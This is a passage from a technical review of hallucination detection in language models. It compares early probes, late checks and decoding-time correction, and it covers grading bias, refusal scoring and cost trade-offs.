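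A late method can also be worse than a good early one. Mrykhin and Malykh's early probe usually beat a plain probe on the finished answer. In Miftakhova and Zaytsev's tests on SQuAD, the entropy of the finished answer's tokens averaged an AUROC of 0.67, below the early probe's 0.78.

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, found the reverse with weaker probes. They tested seven models on 500 trivia questions. For Qwen2.5 7B, a probe before the first token reached an AUROC of 0.63, while the average probability of the answer's tokens reached 0.75. Four tokens later, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.60, though those tokens may not have contained the answer. After correction for testing seven models, such a decline was significant only in Pythia 1.4B.

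### Labels that favor one side

All these scores depend on someone deciding which answers are wrong. Many detector studies have used ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with a reference. It then combines the fraction of the answer that matches with the fraction of the reference that matches. Researchers commonly count an answer as right if the result is at least 0.3.

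Suppose the reference is "1932" and the model writes "The bridge opened in 1932 after four years of work". Only one of the answer's ten words matches, so the score is 0.18 and the rule marks a correct answer as a hallucination. If the reference is "12 May 1932" and the model writes "12 May 1931", two of the three words match, so the score is 0.67 and the rule accepts a wrong answer.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) regraded the answers of two models with GPT-4o mini. On Natural Questions, the AUROC of perplexity, which is higher when the model assigned lower probability to its own words, fell from 0.852 to 0.584 for Mistral 7B. The paper reports a drop of 45.9%, but it divides by the lower score. Relative to the original score, the drop is 31%. The AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.836 to 0.729 on the same answers. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, however, it rose from 0.769 to 0.832.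 In a check of 200 answers, the model grader's agreement score with human annotators was 0.72, compared with 0.14 for ROUGE, though the sample included many answers on which the two graders disagreed.

Grading answers by word overlap penalizes long ones, so a detector that responds to length looks better than it is. For Mistral, the scores of one detector, Eigenscore, correlated at 0.89 with answer length. Overlap grading probably inflates the results of late detectors more, because they can measure the answer's length while early ones have to predict it. Exact matching, which FactCheckmate used, could have a similar effect if a model sometimes writes a full sentence instead of the bare date. Some of the difference between 83.3% and 74.5% may come from recognizing the format of an answer.

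However, answer length is partly a real signal of error. Even with GPT-4o mini as the grader, the average length of ten sampled answers predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral when the prompt included five examples. Semantic entropy reached 0.77 and 0.73.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) found that the ranking of methods changes with the grader, and traced the bias to errors that graders and detectors share through answer length. Grading errors that have nothing to do with the detector cause a different problem. Suppose half the answers are wrong and a grader flips 15% of the labels at random. A detector with a true AUROC of A then appears to have:

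measured AUROC = 0.15 + 0.7 · A

Faulty labels can lower a detector's measured score from 0.90 to 0.78, and even a perfect detector scores only 0.85. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) also found that randomly flipping 15% of test labels made scores too low. But when a language model supplied the faulty labels, detectors based on language models scored too high.

Replacing ROUGE with a model grader therefore doesn't remove the problem. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), people labelled 900 question-and-answer pairs, and automatic labels agreed with a human much less than two humans agreed with each other. Graders that checked strictly against the reference mostly erred by marking correct answers as hallucinations, since an answer can be true without matching the reference.

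Some benchmarks also favor methods that act after the answer is written, because they have the model read ready-made answers instead of writing its own. A detector that reads the answer can then learn to recognize who wrote it, an advantage unavailable to a detector that reads only the question. *PARALLAX* (2026) reports that this raised AUROC by up to 0.43 in four of six widely used collections, and that most established detectors fell to near chance without it. Two trained probes on upper layers still reached 0.91 on one collection, but on RAGTruth every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

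Comparisons also need a rule for scoring refusals, and researchers have used at least three. *The Illusion of Progress* counts refusals as hallucinations, *CHORD* (2026) groups them with correct answers, and *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) leaves them out. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 10 incorrectly, and declines 40. A late detector that only recognises the words "I don't know" has an AUROC of 0.90 if refusals count as hallucinations. If they count as correct, the same detector with its score reversed has an AUROC of 0.72. If they are left out, it has 0.50. An early detector would have to predict the refusals to get the same benefit.

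### A fair test

A fair test uses the same model, questions and grader for every method. It includes plain greedy decoding as a baseline, since some contrastive methods beat sampling mainly by behaving like greedy decoding. Researchers choose every cut-off using a separate set of questions, and people check a sample of the grades. The results report how many answers were right, wrong and withheld, how much computation each method used, and how long a user waits.

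*OpenHalDet* provides a partial comparison, covering detectors. Li and colleagues tested 16 detectors with the same procedure on 17 datasets and measured both AUROC and running time. They found that collecting the evidence, for example by sampling more answers, often takes most of the time. They define a detector as taking a question and an answer as input, and an early probe fits this definition as a detector that ignores the answer.

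The same test would also help compare interventions. Roy and colleagues adjusted the prompt's last hidden state, as FactCheckmate does, but with a fixed direction. They tried six strengths in each of seven models, and no wrong answer became right by exact match. GPT-4o had preferred FactCheckmate's adjusted answers. But the vectors, models and graders all differed, so these results don't show how much better FactCheckmate's vector is.

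We can compare methods from all three moments using the earlier example of a chatbot that gets 300 of 1,000 questions wrong. As before, an early gate flags 70% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones. Suppose a late checker samples ten extra answers to each question and flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, while a decoding method corrects 40 wrong answers but makes 20 right ones wrong.

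| Policy | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Errors among answers given | Answers generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 700 | 300 | 0 | 30.0% | 1,000 |
| Decoding-time correction | 720 | 280 | 0 | 28.0% | 1,000, more slowly |
| Early gate | 490 | 90 | 420 | 15.5% | 580 |
| Late check | 560 | 60 | 380 | 9.7% | 11,000 |

The late check gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the early gate, but at eleven generations per question it generates about 19 times as many answers in total. The better choice depends on how much an answer costs to generate and how much right and wrong answers gain or lose. If generating an answer costs 0.02 cents, the late check costs about 208 cents more. If a right answer is worth 1 cent and a wrong one loses 1 cent, the late check's better results are worth only 100 cents, so the early gate is the better choice. If a right answer is worth 3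 cents and a wrong one loses 3 cents, those results are worth 300 cents and the late check is the better choice.

The extra computation comes from sampling, so a probe on the finished answer avoids it. Kale estimates that measuring confidence after the answer takes 2.2 to 2.5 times as much computation as measuring it before, but this includes writing the answer, which a system that answers every question has to do anyway. An early warning saves computation only if the system then skips the answer or does something else instead.

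A comparison should also measure delay separately. A system can sample the ten extra answers in parallel, so the user doesn't have to wait eleven times as long. But it must hold back the whole answer until the check is complete, so the user can't read the answer as it is being written.

### An early gate and a late check together

A system can combine the two by running the late check only on the 420 questions that the early gate flags and answering the rest directly. If the checker works equally well on flagged and unflagged questions, this gives 658 right answers, 132 wrong ones and 210 withheld. The system can instead decline all the flagged questions and check the other 580 answers, which leaves 392 right and 18 wrong. The table gives each policy's score when a right answer earns 1 point and a withheld one earns 0.

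| Policy | Answers generated | Error costs 1 | Error costs 3 | Error costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early gate alone | 580 | 400 | 220 | −320 |
| Late check alone | 11,000 | 500 | 380 | 20 |
| Late check on flagged questions only | 5,200 | 526 | 262 | −530 |
| Decline flagged questions, check the rest | 6,380 | 374 | 338 | 230 |

Checking only the flagged questions scores highest when the penalty for an error is small, and it takes less than half the computation of checking every question. When the penalty is 9 points, using both filters on every question is best.

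These results depend on the two methods missing different errors. The late check misses 60 errors. If all 60 are among the 90 that the gate misses, declining the flagged questions and checking the rest leaves 60 wrong answers instead of 18. With 392 right answers, the error rate is 13.3%, higher than with the late check alone. This could happen with associated errors, which are hard to catch either before the answer is written or by resampling.

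Phillips and colleagues' results suggest that the overlap is incomplete, since adding an early probe's score to semantic entropy lowered the error rate their system could reach. *CALIBER* offers weaker support. On questions unlike its training data, the 7B model raised its confidence after answering by an average of 5.0 percentage points for right answers and lowered it by 3.6 for wrong ones, so the second estimate adds only a little to the first.

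An early gate can also determine which answers need checking. *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026) describes HaluGate, which first classifies whether the user's request needs a factual check. A request for a poem skips the remaining steps. For requests that need the check, a second classifier marks unsupported passages in the finished answer, and a third separates the passages that contradict the source from those that merely lack support in it. The first step identifies requests that call for facts, so it doesn't have to predict whether the model will make an error.

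*Risk-aware Selective Prompting for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead uses the early signal to choose which questions about images get a prompt asking the model to verify its answer. Verification can make right answers wrong as well as fix wrong ones, so the method uses it only above a risk threshold chosen on separate questions.

*A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (2024) analyses a related choice between sending a question straight to the most suitable model and trying a cheap model first, then checking its answer. The second approach is more efficient only if the late estimate of quality is much better than the early one. The early estimate remains useful after the first answer because it helps predict whether another model would do better. By this reasoning, a late probe adds little on Kale's factual questions, where the improved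 early predictor is only 0.025 AUROC behind, and much more for Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA, where the gap is 0.139.
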